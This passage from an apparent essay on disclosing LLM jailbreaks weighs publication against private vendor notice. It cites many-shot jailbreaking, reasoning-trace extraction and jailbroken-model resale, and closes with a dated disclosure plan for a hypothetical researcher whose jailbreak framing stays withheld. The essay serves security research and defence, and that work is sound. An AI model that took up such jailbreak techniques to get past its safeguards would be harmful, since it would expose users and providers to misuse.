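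Anthropic had a similar experience with many-shot jailbreaking. Training the model to refuse such prompts only meant that attackers needed longer ones. A method that checks and modifies prompts before they reach the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Even at that rate, an attacker who has read the paper and keeps trying could still succeed.

Suppose ten attackers already use a technique and a provider takes 60 days to fix it after a private report, which allows 600 attacker-days of use. If the researcher publishes immediately, 1,000 more attackers might learn the technique, but the embarrassed provider might fix it in five days, which allows 5,050 attacker-days. With the other invented numbers unchanged, immediate publication does less harm only if more than about 90 attackers already had the technique. An incomplete fix strengthens the case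 for telling the provider first, because some of the new attackers would keep a working tool.

Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model gives attackers an advantage that no company can take away, but the advantage may be small, because an attacker who can retrain a downloaded model doesn't need a jailbreak. The greater danger is that a technique developed on an open-weight model also works on more capable commercial models. Bos's framing may be one such technique.

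#### Would attackers have found it anyway?

Zou et al. and Anthropic both said yes, and *Blind Compliance* points out that many jailbreaks are already widely available. The Open Measures study covered by IT Brew showed that attackers have their own research community.

Researchers who want to publish have an incentive to believe this, however, and it isn't always true. Nasr and colleagues remarked that people had used ChatGPT for more than a billion hours before anyone noticed its weakness. That shows that a simple attack can go unreported for a long time, but not that the flaw was unknown, because an attacker who found it would have had good reason to keep quiet.

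How a researcher found a technique is some evidence of how easily others will find it. Bos found hers by accident while running a benchmark, so other people who run benchmarks could find it too. A team that needed six months and a large computing budget would have less reason to assume that attackers would soon find the same technique.

#### Evidence of misuse and repair

There is good evidence that reporting vulnerabilities leads to repairs. In one case, companies were told twice about a vulnerability involving reasoning traces, the working notes that some models produce before answering. Green disclosed the original vulnerability in May 2026 and said that the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* describes a later report that gave the providers full technical details and early findings from the researchers' scans of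 public datasets. All the model providers acknowledged this report, and the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. The timing suggests that evidence of real exposure persuaded the companies to act, though they may already have been working on a fix.

In most of these cases the companies received private notice before publication, so publication itself can't be credited with the first fix. The prospect of publication may have made the companies act faster, but nobody can tell by how much, because researchers who never intend to publish rarely leave a record for comparison.

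The benefit of publication is clearer later, when other people use the published techniques as tests. FAR.AI's leaderboard tested models this way, and some companies' models resisted the techniques far better than others, although every company could have read the same papers. The results suggest that publication helps companies that act on it but puts other companies' customers at risk. But the comparison is useful to customers and governments, who couldn't have made it if the techniques had stayed secret.

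The evidence that published jailbreaks cause harm is thinner. Criminals sell jailbroken access to models, as the resale of Grok showed, but neither that case nor the Open Measures study, as IT Brew describes it, links a crime to an academic paper. This is only weakly reassuring, because a criminal who copies a technique from a paper has no reason to cite it, and a provider's logs would show only that somebody used it. Providers could produce better evidence by checking whether attempts to use a technique rise after its publication and whether those attempts succeed.

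The case for publishing methods after a warning looks strong for ordinary jailbreaks, because the methods add little to what attackers already share and give defenders material for testing. The case for publishing exact prompts is much weaker when a technique gets a model to help with weapons, because a few successful copycats could cause more harm than many careful replications would prevent.

### A publication plan for Bos

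Bos's finding affects the two companies whose chatbots she tested and the developer of the open-weight model. Suppose she tested the chatbots on November 30, 2026, and received the warning about her account the next day. Her workshop deadline is then January 11, 2027. She can meet that deadline and still give all three vendors 90 days' notice by separating the results from the framing.

| Date | What Bos does | What the public learns |
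|---|---|---|
| December 2, 2026 | Sends each vendor a report, with the January and March dates | Nothing |
| December 16 | Writes again, through other channels, to any vendor that hasn't replied | Nothing |
| January 4, 2027 | Sends all three a draft and asks for factual corrections by January 8 | Nothing |
| January 11 | Submits the paper without the framing | Nothing, unless the workshop posts submissions |
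| When the workshop releases its papers | Posts the same version online | The results and a broad description of the weakness |
| March 2 | Decides how much of the framing to publish | The method or the full wording, depending on the replies |
| April 1 | Ends any extension she has granted | The same, if she waited |

The January paper can include all ten questions and the first chatbot's results with and without the framing. She should report the counts rather than an 80% success rate, because eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. She should present the second chatbot's answers only as a preliminary observation, and make sure that the broad description doesn't reveal the framing.

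Reviewers may reasonably complain that they can't check a method she won't describe. Before submitting, she should ask the organizers whether they can restrict a confidential appendix to named reviewers, as MLCommons suggests for sensitive evidence. Some workshops post every submission publicly, so she shouldn't upload the framing there. If the organizers can't keep it private, she may have to accept a higher risk of rejection or wait for a later workshop.

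What she publishes on March 2 should depend mostly on whether the framing gets models to give dangerous answers. She should ask all three vendors that question in her first report.

If they tell her that it works only on harmless questions, she can publish everything, including the exact wording. If it unlocks dangerous answers on any of the three models, she should publish a general description and withhold the wording, even if both companies have fixed their chatbots. People will still have unrepaired copies of the open-weight model, and other companies' models, which she never tested, may be vulnerable. She can offer the wording privately to researchers whose institutions she can verify.

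If a company needs longer than 90 days, Bos could agree to wait until April 1 if the company explains what remains unfixed and when it expects to finish. A general request for more time shouldn't be enough, and one company's delay shouldn't stop her from publishing results about the other two models.

If no vendor replies, she can apply the standard OpenAI uses for other companies' flaws and publish without permission. She should still withhold the exact wording, because the lack of a reply isn't evidence of how dangerous that wording is. If somebody else posts the framing first, she has little reason left to wait. She should alert all three vendors that day and publish earlier than planned, with advice on how to test for the weakness.

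Bos can set these dates herself only if she hasn't signed an NDA or accepted other terms that limit when she may publish.
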